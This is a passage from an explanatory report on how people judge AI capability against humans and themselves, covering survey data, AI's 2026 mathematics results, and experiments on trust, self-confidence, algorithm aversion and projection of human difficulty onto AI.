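For financial advice, the share saying "worse" fell by six points. Changes of five to seven points are unlikely to be chance in samples this large. In all three areas where opinion improved, people moved mainly to saying that AI does the task about as well as a person. The share saying "better" grew only for homework, from 26% to 29%, a rise small enough to be doubtful after allowing for weighting.

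This pattern suggests that AI's reputation improved mostly among people who had rated it low. If everyone's opinion had risen by the same amount, some people would have moved from "worse" to "about as well" and others from "about as well" to "better". Suppose opinions of AI driving follow a bell curve and 10% of people said "better" in 2023. An equal rise in everyone's opinion large enough to cut "worse" from 68% to 61% would have lifted "better" to about 14%. But Gallup found little change in the "better" share on any task except homework.

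Gallup concludes that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task it asked about in both years. That summary is fair for hiring, but less so for homework. In 2023, 40% said AI was worse than a person at helping with homework, 34% said it was about as good and 26% said it was better. More people chose "worse" than "better", as Gallup says, but 60% thought AI was at least as good as a person.

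The word "person" is also ambiguous. A respondent who rates AI's medical advice may be comparing it with a doctor's or with that of a relative who has no medical training. In August 2025, YouGov specified professionals when it asked 1,122 adults how AI would compare in ten years' time. For translation, 57% expected AI to be better, compared with 44% for software and 32% for diagnosing illness.

Gallup's 2026 survey also shows that people don't necessarily like AI more when they think it is more capable. Fewer people called AI worse than a person at driving or giving advice in 2026 than in 2023, but the share who thought it does more harm than good was about the same (40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, after a dip to 31% in 2025). The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 75% to 79%. Adults under 30 turned against AI most sharply. In 2023 they were much more likely than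 older people to think AI could match or beat humans at the tasks on Gallup's list, and only 30% of them thought it did more harm than good. By 2026, 47% thought so, and the share of them with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had dropped from 30% to 20% in a single year.

Advertising made with AI was unpopular too. According to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 49% felt negative about companies using AI to create ads and 19% felt positive.

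### When the public can be marked right or wrong

For several of Gallup's tasks, no fair comparison of AI with people exists to check these opinions against. Hiring is the clearest case. An employer learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't count the good candidates that a manager or a program missed. People also want more than one thing from a recruiter. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) found that Americans thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants alike but worse at seeing someone's potential. Anyone giving hiring a single score would have to decide how much each of these matters.

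For driving, one can at least compare AI with people by counting crashes per mile on the same roads in the same weather. But that count would cover one company's cars in the cities it had chosen, while the respondent may have been thinking of the driver-assistance system in a neighbour's car. For medical advice, exam questions are easy to mark, but much of the skill with real patients lies in finding out what they have left unsaid. With financial advice, a lucky year can also make bad advice look good. The 61% who still rate AI below a person at driving may be right or wrong, depending on the car, the road and the person.

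The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tested American voters on whether AI could already do each of 16 things. It classed the 24% who got at least 12 right as "high", the 61% who got 8 to 11 right as "moderate" and the remaining 15% as "low". The middle category is generous, because if each item had two possible answers, someone guessing at random would average 8 and would land in "moderate" more often than not. Most voters may therefore have done only a little better than chance.

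Mathematics offers the clearest comparison, because a proof is either correct or not. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI "will be able to solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't". The question was about the future, but one day earlier *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (Sexton, 2026) had reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge said he had solved the hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

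Alpöge's announcement came after six months of similar news. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the change to the middle of May, just after Gallup had finished its interviews. That month OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported. The conjecture, which had been open since 1946, concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says, roughly, that if a polynomial map stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it never sends two different points to the same place. Fortune (2026) described a map that meets this condition but sends three points to the same place. By 11 November, according to Ball's *Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (2026), an AI company had put a large collection of proofs online, some of them once-in-a-century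 breakthroughs.

By the ordinary standard of who solved the problem, "no" was already the wrong answer to YouGov's question when people gave it. Someone who answered "no" could still defend it by pointing to the word "can't", since the fact that nobody had solved a problem doesn't prove that nobody could. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, published in August, sorted AI's results up to then into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new uses of known techniques that experts had missed or not thought of trying. The unit distance result was of the second kind, and human researchers took only a week to adapt its method and disprove another major conjecture. On this reading, AI had done what the best mathematicians hadn't done, which is not quite what YouGov asked. But the same defence could be made against any proof by AI, since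 one can always say that a human might have found it eventually.

Even in mathematics, how well AI compares with people depends on which people are chosen. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes a formal test from June in which mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research and referees marked the solutions of several AI systems. The best system solved six, and Castelvecchi reported in *Nature* that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. But each contributor had supplied a solution in their own field, so AI was being compared with a team of specialists rather than any one mathematician. A single professor facing all ten problems might well have scored below six. AI had also gone well past the June result by November.

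Experts sometimes underestimated AI more than the public did. In the forecasting survey described earlier, ordinary Americans gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so Alpöge's announcement favours the public's forecast over the experts'.

YouGov's July result on complex reasoning is harder to judge as right or wrong. In that survey, 28% of respondents said that AI was worse than humans at questions requiring complex reasoning. The Jacobian counterexample came out on 19 July, while YouGov was still collecting answers, and by the standard of research mathematics those respondents were out of date. But a respondent who had watched a chatbot plan an impossible train journey had seen it fail at a reasoning problem that most adults could have solved.

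## Comparing a system with oneself

YouGov asked people only once to compare AI's thinking with their own. Researchers can learn more by having the same person repeatedly estimate an AI system's score and their own, then checking whether the two estimates rise and fall together.

### Estimating two scores

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of either an "AI system" or another person with a name such as Anna or Felix. A third of them never saw the true scores. The rest saw both true scores after every set, and for this group Kelly and colleagues chose AI models that did about as well as the human partners on each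 topic.

Without feedback, participants put other people 0.8 points above themselves on average and AI 3.0 points above. The 0.8-point gap fits earlier findings that people often think they are worse than others at difficult tasks. The 3.0-point gap is a very favourable verdict on AI in the sense of V = A − Y, with oneself as the yardstick.

That figure doesn't show how participants arrived at A. They may have started from their own score and added something for the machine, or they may have had a separate idea of what computers can do. Kelly and colleagues compared three models of the process. All three use the item response formula, in which success depends on ability minus difficulty, but apply it to the abilities and difficulties participants perceived.

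- **Same as me:** the participant credits the other party with their own ability and expects the same sets to be hard for both.
- **Me plus a difference:** the other party's ability is the participant's own plus an amount δ, and the same sets are hard for both.
- **Independent of me:** the participant has separate ideas of the other party's ability and of which sets it will find hard.

Kelly and colleagues fitted each model to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the estimates in the next round. The table shows their results, converted to the typical probability that a model assigned to a participant's actual estimate. Random guessing among the 13 possible scores would give 7.7%.

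| Model | Other person, feedback | AI, feedback | Other person, no feedback | AI, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as me | 6.8% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 0.3% |
| Me plus a difference | 13.5% | 11.3% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| Independent of me | 11.9% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 17.0% |

When participants received feedback, "me plus a difference" was the best model of how they judged other people, while the independent model was slightly better for AI. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people's views of themselves mattered less when they judged AI than when they judged other people. Without feedback, "me plus a difference" was slightly better for AI too, so participants' views of themselves still mattered somewhat. But the raw estimates from that group support the conclusion, because participants who thought they had done badly on a set also gave lower estimates for the other person, while their estimates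 for AI stayed about the same.

The model comparison reveals less about perceived ability than it seems to, because δ can take any value, so "me plus a difference" fits almost any opinion of how able the other party is. The model also assumes that, within a topic, the sets that were hard for the participant are hard for the other party too. Its success with human partners therefore mainly shows that people expect others to struggle where they struggled themselves, and that they expect this less of AI.

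The claim that people judge AI by themselves could mean that they estimate an AI system's ability from their own, or that they compare its ability with their own. The experiment counts against the first meaning but leaves the second open. If the second is true, the experiment's result makes a person's own skill matter more. Suppose everyone expects an AI system to get 9 out of 12 questions right, whatever score they expect for themselves. Someone who expects to get 4 right sees the AI as five points ahead, while someone who expects to get 8 right sees it as one point ahead. If people's estimates of AI rose with their estimates of themselves, as their estimates of human partners did, the two leads would be closer together.

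Feedback corrected the estimates only partly. Participants adjusted their view of the partner within four to six sets and then changed it little. By the end, they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. Their views of themselves were even harder to shift. Some had a partner who scored about three points less than the average participant, yet after 15 rounds of feedback they predicted roughly equal scores for the partner and themselves. Participants also expected skill in one topic to carry over to the others more for an AI system than for a person, although the AI and human partners had similarly uneven scores across topics.

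The AI models in the experiment predate ChatGPT and were far weaker than today's. This hardly matters for the participants without feedback, since they never learned how the models had done. The date of the experiment, January 2023, does matter for them, because few people then had much experience of chatbots. The task is a more serious limitation. People expect computers to be good at trivia, so participants already had an idea of the machine and little need to start from their own abilities. Kelly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bos and colleagues in which people did start from their own abilities when predicting the answers of an image-recognition system.

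### When AI's work changes the yardstick

Seeing an AI system's work can also change what people think of themselves. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people the same creative work, but told half of them that generative AI had made it and the other half that another survey participant had. The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have made something better.

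| Work | Participants | Confidence if "AI" made it | Confidence if a "person" made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Good or bad caption | 802 | 3.61 | 3.19 |
| Story (repeat) | 802, shared with the next row | 5.36 | 4.37 |
| Factual paragraph | | 3.05 | 3.03 |

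In every creative field, people were more confident in their own abilities after seeing work labelled as AI-generated. The poem was by Robert Frost, so nearly everyone who felt able to improve on it was presumably mistaken. For a short factual explanation of rain, the label made no difference to confidence, and participants thought AI and people were equally good at writing such paragraphs. This supports Reich and Teeny's explanation that people compare themselves with AI and feel more capable where they think AI is weak. If the label simply made people boastful, it should have raised their confidence in factual writing too.

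"I could have made a better one" compares one's own skill with the AI's, so agreement can rise because people think more of their own skill or less of the AI's. Participants rated the "AI" authors as less skilled, which could explain much of the effect without any change in how they saw themselves.

The caption experiment provides better evidence that people's opinion of themselves changed. Participants wrote their own captions, and those who had seen an "AI" caption rated theirs as funnier than those who had seen a "human" one did (3.52 against 3.16). This change was about half as large as the change in the comparison. Three raters who didn't know which group had written which caption found no difference between them, so the higher self-ratings did not reflect better captions. In the first story experiment, 23.5% of those who had seen an "AI" story were willing to write one themselves, compared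 with 14.5% of those who had seen a "human" one.

Even these results don't show that seeing AI's work raises confidence above its normal level, because every experiment in the table compared AI with a person and none had a group that saw no work. Gerber and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that people usually rate themselves lower after seeing someone better, so the "human" work may have lowered confidence while the "AI" work left it unchanged. The surveys also took only one to three minutes and recruited only British and American participants, and none checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

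The effect also depends on AI's reputation. In two further experiments with 800 people each, Reich and Teeny described the author as having more or less emotional depth, or as more or less authentic. More flattering descriptions lowered participants' confidence, whether the author was AI or human. If people come to think that AI writes better stories than they do, reading its stories may discourage them.

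Losing to a machine can also motivate people. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes experiments by Spatola and Normand, each with about 75 students, who took an intelligence test against an "artificial agent" that was actually a recording of a pulsating blob. Students who heard that the agent had beaten them in the first half got no more answers right in the second half than the other students, but they reached the right answers faster. They evidently cared about the comparison, although the experimenters had drawn attention to it by announcing the scores.

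### Trust minus self-confidence

Self-comparison may matter more for what people do with a machine than for how capable they think it is. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray studied people running a simulated factory that they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They suggested that operators choose by weighing their trust in the controller against their confidence in their own manual control. In its simplest form the account is another subtraction:

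R = T − S

T is trust in the machine and S is self-confidence. The operator tends to leave the machine in charge when R is positive and to take over when it is negative. Two operators who trust a controller equally may therefore use it differently because one is more confident of doing the job by hand. This resembles V = A − Y with oneself as the yardstick, but trust is broader than perceived capability because it can also include whether the machine will fail without warning.

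Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the account with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators repeatedly rated their trust and self-confidence while the plant developed faults. A statistical model using both ratings and each operator's own bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used three automatic controllers. Those figures are high partly because the model included the biases, which reflected operators' general attitudes to automation, such as a preference for doing things by hand. R = T − S alone leaves out such preferences.

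Later experiments support the basic idea. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people managed a warehouse or watched for hostile ships. In all three, the difference between trust and self-confidence was related to automation use. Making the task harder had less consistent effects. In the warehouse task, it changed neither participants' self-confidence nor their use of automation, which fits the account if difficulty affects automation use by making people doubt themselves.

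The same pattern appears with generative AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people working on planning tasks could ask an AI system for advice, and the researchers measured how closely the final answer resembled that advice on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra unit of self-confidence lowered the resemblance by 0.03, and each extra unit of confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. The two effects were additive, as they would be if people subtracted their self-confidence from their confidence in the AI, but both were small. Other factors, such as the plan itself, must explain much of whether people copy an AI's plan.

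A less confident person may be right to take more advice, because confidence is often a sign of knowledge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) accounts for this by controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. In 206 cases where a participant's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's, each step up a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at one confidence level would have a 37% chance at the next level up. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 27 participants, but confidence seems to keep people from switching even when they are no more likely to be correct.

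### Weight of advice

Most research on advice uses numerical estimates instead of a choice between manual and automatic control. A participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice and makes a final estimate. The researcher then calculates the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a jar holds 100 sweets, an adviser says 140, and you change your answer to 110. You have moved your answer by 10, and the gap between your guess and the adviser's was 40, so the weight of the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if you kept your first answer and 1 if you adopted the adviser's.

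If the adviser is another person picked at random, it is usually best to average the two guesses, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Most people give it less, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found an average weight of 0.37 when the description of the adviser suggested neither high nor low quality. The average was only 0.48 even when the description suggested high quality.

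People who give little weight to an AI system's advice may distrust all advice or think highly of their own judgment, rather than distrust AI in particular.

### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known experiments on the subject predate ChatGPT, and their "algorithms" were statistical models or simple averages. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Reproducing the original findings* repeats their analysis of one study, in which 1,036 people chose whether a model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Of those who had not seen the model perform, 57% chose it, but only 43% of those who had seen it did, even though its average error was about half theirs and choosing it would have earned them more. Seeing their own errors had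 no detectable effect on which forecasts people chose.

Most participants in this study chose the model when they knew nothing about its record. The aversion came from seeing it fail. They may have judged the model against error-free performance and themselves against an ordinary person, so that the same mistake counted more against the model.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants the same advice and varied only its stated source. The advice was always an average of other people's answers, so they could truthfully attribute it to people or to an algorithm. When 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they weighted the advice at 0.45 if it was attributed to "an algorithm" and 0.30 if it was attributed to other people. Participants also favoured the algorithm when predicting the rank of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attracted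 one stranger would be to another (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last result, the researchers on average expected participants to favour the advice from people.

A further experiment asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. 88% of participants preferred an algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on the rating scale), but participants rated their confidence in their own estimate at 2.86, compared with 2.53 for another participant's. In terms of R = T − S, T was nearly the same in both groups, and S was higher when people compared the algorithm with themselves. Much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be people's confidence in themselves.

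People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was a single person. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight (0.34 against 0.24). But one's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314 guesses, so the right weight was close to 1. Participants therefore underused the algorithm's advice by more than they underused the human's.

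*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average bias against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The bias had shrunk over time, especially in judgements of AI's performance and competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments had exaggerated it.

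A second meta-analysis, by Jackson Lu and colleagues, covers 163 studies. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), they found that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. So someone might want AI to detect fraud but a doctor to make a diagnosis, even if they thought AI was better at both. Guessing a stranger's weight is impersonal, so Logg's participants had no reason to want a human.

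People may also object to AI advice only when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when only evaluating it. A person can therefore rate an AI-written health plan as highly as a doctor's and still follow the doctor's. People also don't always act on the preferences they state. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, participants said they preferred humans on politics and algorithms on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much they changed their forecasts in response to the advice.

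Seeing an algorithm make mistakes doesn't always put people off either. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues reported two preregistered studies in which participants learned that an algorithm was good but not perfect. The researchers expected this to produce aversion, but participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from the algorithm than from a person. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and themselves, so the two results conflict less directly than they seem to. People who wouldn't hand a whole decision to a machine may still be willing to adjust their own answer towards the machine's.

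These findings are mostly about whether people prefer AI to another person. People could show no bias between AI and human advisers and still trust themselves more than either.

### Experts who discount advice

If self-confidence makes people rely less on AI, experts should be the most reluctant to take its advice. Logg and colleagues tested this with 70 American national security professionals and 301 people from Mechanical Turk, who guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast three events. The professionals relied less on all advice than the laypeople did. Rebholz (2023) modelled the same data and also found that the laypeople favoured the algorithm, while the experts treated advice from algorithms and people alike. The experts thought they needed less help from anyone, and were not especially averse to algorithms. Professionals may also have other motives, such as a fear of losing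 their rank to a machine.

Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the experts less accurate, since laypeople who received its advice made better forecasts than the experts did. The evidence for this is thin. The study used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The advice scored 0.08 on whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, 0.42 on whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by mid-2017, and 1.55 on whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. Its average was 0.68, so experts who adopted it completely would have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.50. The experts and laypeople also differed in other ways besides how they treated advice, and three events are too few to separate skill from luck.

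Lie detection is a clearer case of misplaced self-confidence, since most people do no better than chance at judging whether others are lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 members of the public verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further participants departed from it, particularly when it called a statement a lie. Their changes made the verdicts less accurate or had no effect on accuracy. Participants departed from the verdicts partly because they overestimated their own ability to spot lies, though people may also dislike accusing someone on the basis of a machine's verdict. Some of the effect could be an artefact of the scale, since a cautious answer near the middle is further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one.

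Radiologists are a more demanding test because they have expertise and the AI's advice is often good. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, when both partly reflected the same information. If a radiologist and an AI system both detect a shadow on the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two opinions based on separate information.

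Always deferring to an AI can lead to worse decisions, even when it does at least as well as a person on average. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with algorithms on chest X-rays. The radiologists did no better on average, but for several conditions at least two of them beat the algorithm on a sizeable minority of patients. Such a radiologist would benefit from overruling the algorithm only for those patients, so identifying them matters more than deciding how much weight to give the AI overall.

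Discounting the AI's advice also offers some protection when the AI is wrong. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), doctors who were not radiologists depended more on the AI than radiologists did, and its mistakes misled them more. Experts do sometimes benefit from AI support. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), it made radiologists more accurate and better at knowing when they were right. The second improvement may be more useful, because a radiologist whose confidence matches their accuracy will tend to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

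Most of these experiments are short, whereas a hospital radiologist may use the same program for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They must have seen it make many mistakes in that time, yet they came to agree with it more, contrary to what Dietvorst's experiment would suggest. They had also seen it succeed many times, and the fall in rejections could partly reflect improvements to the program.

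Radiologists using the same program still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the clots it flagged and others almost none. In other cases, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans for these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but others may have been correct, since a clot can dissolve with treatment.

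## Predicting AI from what people find easy or hard

Most people form an opinion of an AI system after seeing far fewer of its answers than the thousands a radiologist sees over years of using the same program. They have to guess how it would do at tasks they haven't tried, and they can base that guess on what they know about other people. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add two fractions, so a user who has watched a chatbot solve the equation may not bother to check the fractions. This guess can be badly wrong for a machine. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) worked out how such human projection should affect people's opinions of AI, then tested their predictions in online experiments and with a parenting chatbot.

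### One ability and one ranking of tasks

Dreyfuss and Raux describe an observer who assumes that a system has a single level of ability, θ, across a field such as mathematics. Each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty, as in the item response formula. Teachers assume something similar when they judge a pupil's mathematical ability from a one-hour exam.

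The model also needs a condition on how much each result reveals. Compare a strong agent (θ′) with a weak one (θ), on a hard task (δ′) and an easy one (δ). The strong agent's success rate must exceed the weak agent's by a larger factor on the hard task:

p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

The strong agent also fails less often at both tasks, but the ratio of the two failure rates must be closer to 1 on the hard task, where even strong agents often fail:

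[1 − p(θ′, δ′)] / [1 − p(θ, δ′)] ≥ [1 − p(θ′, δ)] / [1 − p(θ, δ)]

It follows that a success is better evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and a failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easy. (The paper prints the second inequality the other way round, which would make hard failures more damaging than easy ones and contradict its own prediction.)

So far this could describe how people judge each other. Projection enters when the observer has to decide which tasks are hard for a machine:

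perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0, where the observer correctly judges which tasks are hard for the machine, to 1, where the observer ranks tasks purely by how hard they are for people. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula from an observer who starts with human difficulty and adjusts it using a rough impression of the machine, with a rougher impression giving a higher λ. They don't insist on calling human projection a bias, because a newcomer who knows nothing else about a machine may do well to start from what people find hard.

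### A worked example

In an invented example, an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak system passes 60% and 10%. The observer sees one result and updates by Bayes' rule. Because the starting odds are even, the new probability that the system is strong is the chance of that result from a strong system, divided by the sum of its chances from a strong system and a weak one. If the system fails an easy task, that probability is 5 / (5 + 40), or about 11%.

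| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | New belief that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failure | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Hard failure | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Easy success | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Hard success | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The new belief also changes how the observer expects the system to do on the next task. Before seeing any results, the observer expected the system to pass a hard task 35% of the time. After seeing it fail an easy task, the observer lowers this to 16%. After seeing it pass a hard task, the observer expects it to pass easy tasks 90% of the time, up from 78%.

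These conclusions are sensible for a person but can be wrong for an AI system. Suppose the system passes 80% of both easy and hard tasks because its failures are unrelated to what people find hard. Failing an easy task is then no worse a sign than failing a hard one. The observer who saw it fail an easy task expects it to pass 16% of hard tasks, which is 64 points too low. The observer who saw it pass a hard task expects it to pass 90% of easy tasks, which is 10 points too high.

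### What people expected of ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux found a real system much like this. They collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured the difficulty of each by the share of online adults who got it wrong. People answered 67% correctly on average, while the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. ChatGPT missed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a question did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

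Participants in the next experiment expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people found harder. Each attempted ten of the questions and estimated the chance that either ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) had answered each one correctly. For each 10-point rise in the share of people who missed a question, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). Their average estimate for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right, but their estimates were too high on the easiest questions (about 90%) and too low on the hardest (about 65%).

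People may project human difficulty onto AI as much as they do onto other people, but think AI is better at mathematics. The slope for ChatGPT was about half as steep as the slope for people, but 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%. Participants couldn't go any higher for the easiest questions, which flattens the slope. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the slope for people was −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT. This comparison is rough because it selects participants by their answers.

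The experiment also can't show whether participants judged AI by what they thought was hard for people in general or by what was hard for themselves. They had just tried each question, and may have used their own difficulty to estimate everyone else's. Only the second would mean that they were judging AI by their own abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) comes closer to isolating the role of the self, though it is about choices rather than abilities. People's own choices influenced their predictions of AI's choices about as much as they influenced their predictions of other people's. The ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 across problems and was usually below 1.

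To test how a single result changes people's minds, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict ChatGPT's success on a hard question, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the prediction. The results matched the model. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on a question that 80% of people miss raised expectations by about 11 points more than a success on one that 10% miss, and a failure on the easier question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on the harder one.

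The result for successes has another possible explanation. The question participants had to predict was always hard, so a success on another hard question may have counted for more simply because the two were alike. Similarity can't explain the result for failures, because failure on the easy question had the larger effect even though that question was less like the one participants had to predict. The result for failures is consistent with an earlier experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made its errors on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

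### Morgan and the black box

A wrong estimate does little harm unless someone acts on it. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. For each of 60 practice problems, participants chose either a person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten new problems from each set.

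| Who solves the problems | Expected score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do the easy set, AI the hard set | 14.4 |
| AI does both | 13.2 |
| People do both | 10.1 |

In theory, an observer who projects completely will never settle on dividing the work. Such an observer concludes that an AI that beats people at hard problems has more ability, so it must also beat them at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux expected a humanlike AI to encourage this thinking. They introduced one group to "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. They introduced the other group to a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. 55% of the Morgan group divided the work correctly, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

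Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the difference in correct choices is less certain than the difference in overuse. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced overuse but did not increase the share of correct choices. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many of those participants hadn't realised which problems people found hard, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which alone could have discouraged them from using it for everything. But the gap in overuse was still about 20 points after the researchers controlled for initial expectations.

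Overuse was also a small mistake here. Giving the AI everything meant losing about one correct answer in 20, whereas refusing to use it would have meant losing more than four.

### Errors that no person would make

Projection can also involve the kind of error an AI makes, because people notice whether a person might have made the same one. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and shows the answer prepared for it. The staff have checked every answer, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake than the second.

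The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this. In each pair, parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones, varying only whether the bad ones were reasonable. Unreasonable errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

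Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in quality can't explain their difference in opinion. The unreasonable errors should arguably have worried parents less, because they are easier to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong, but might miss a subtler misunderstanding. The effect on actual use is less certain because the numbers are small. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey.

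### From one answer to another

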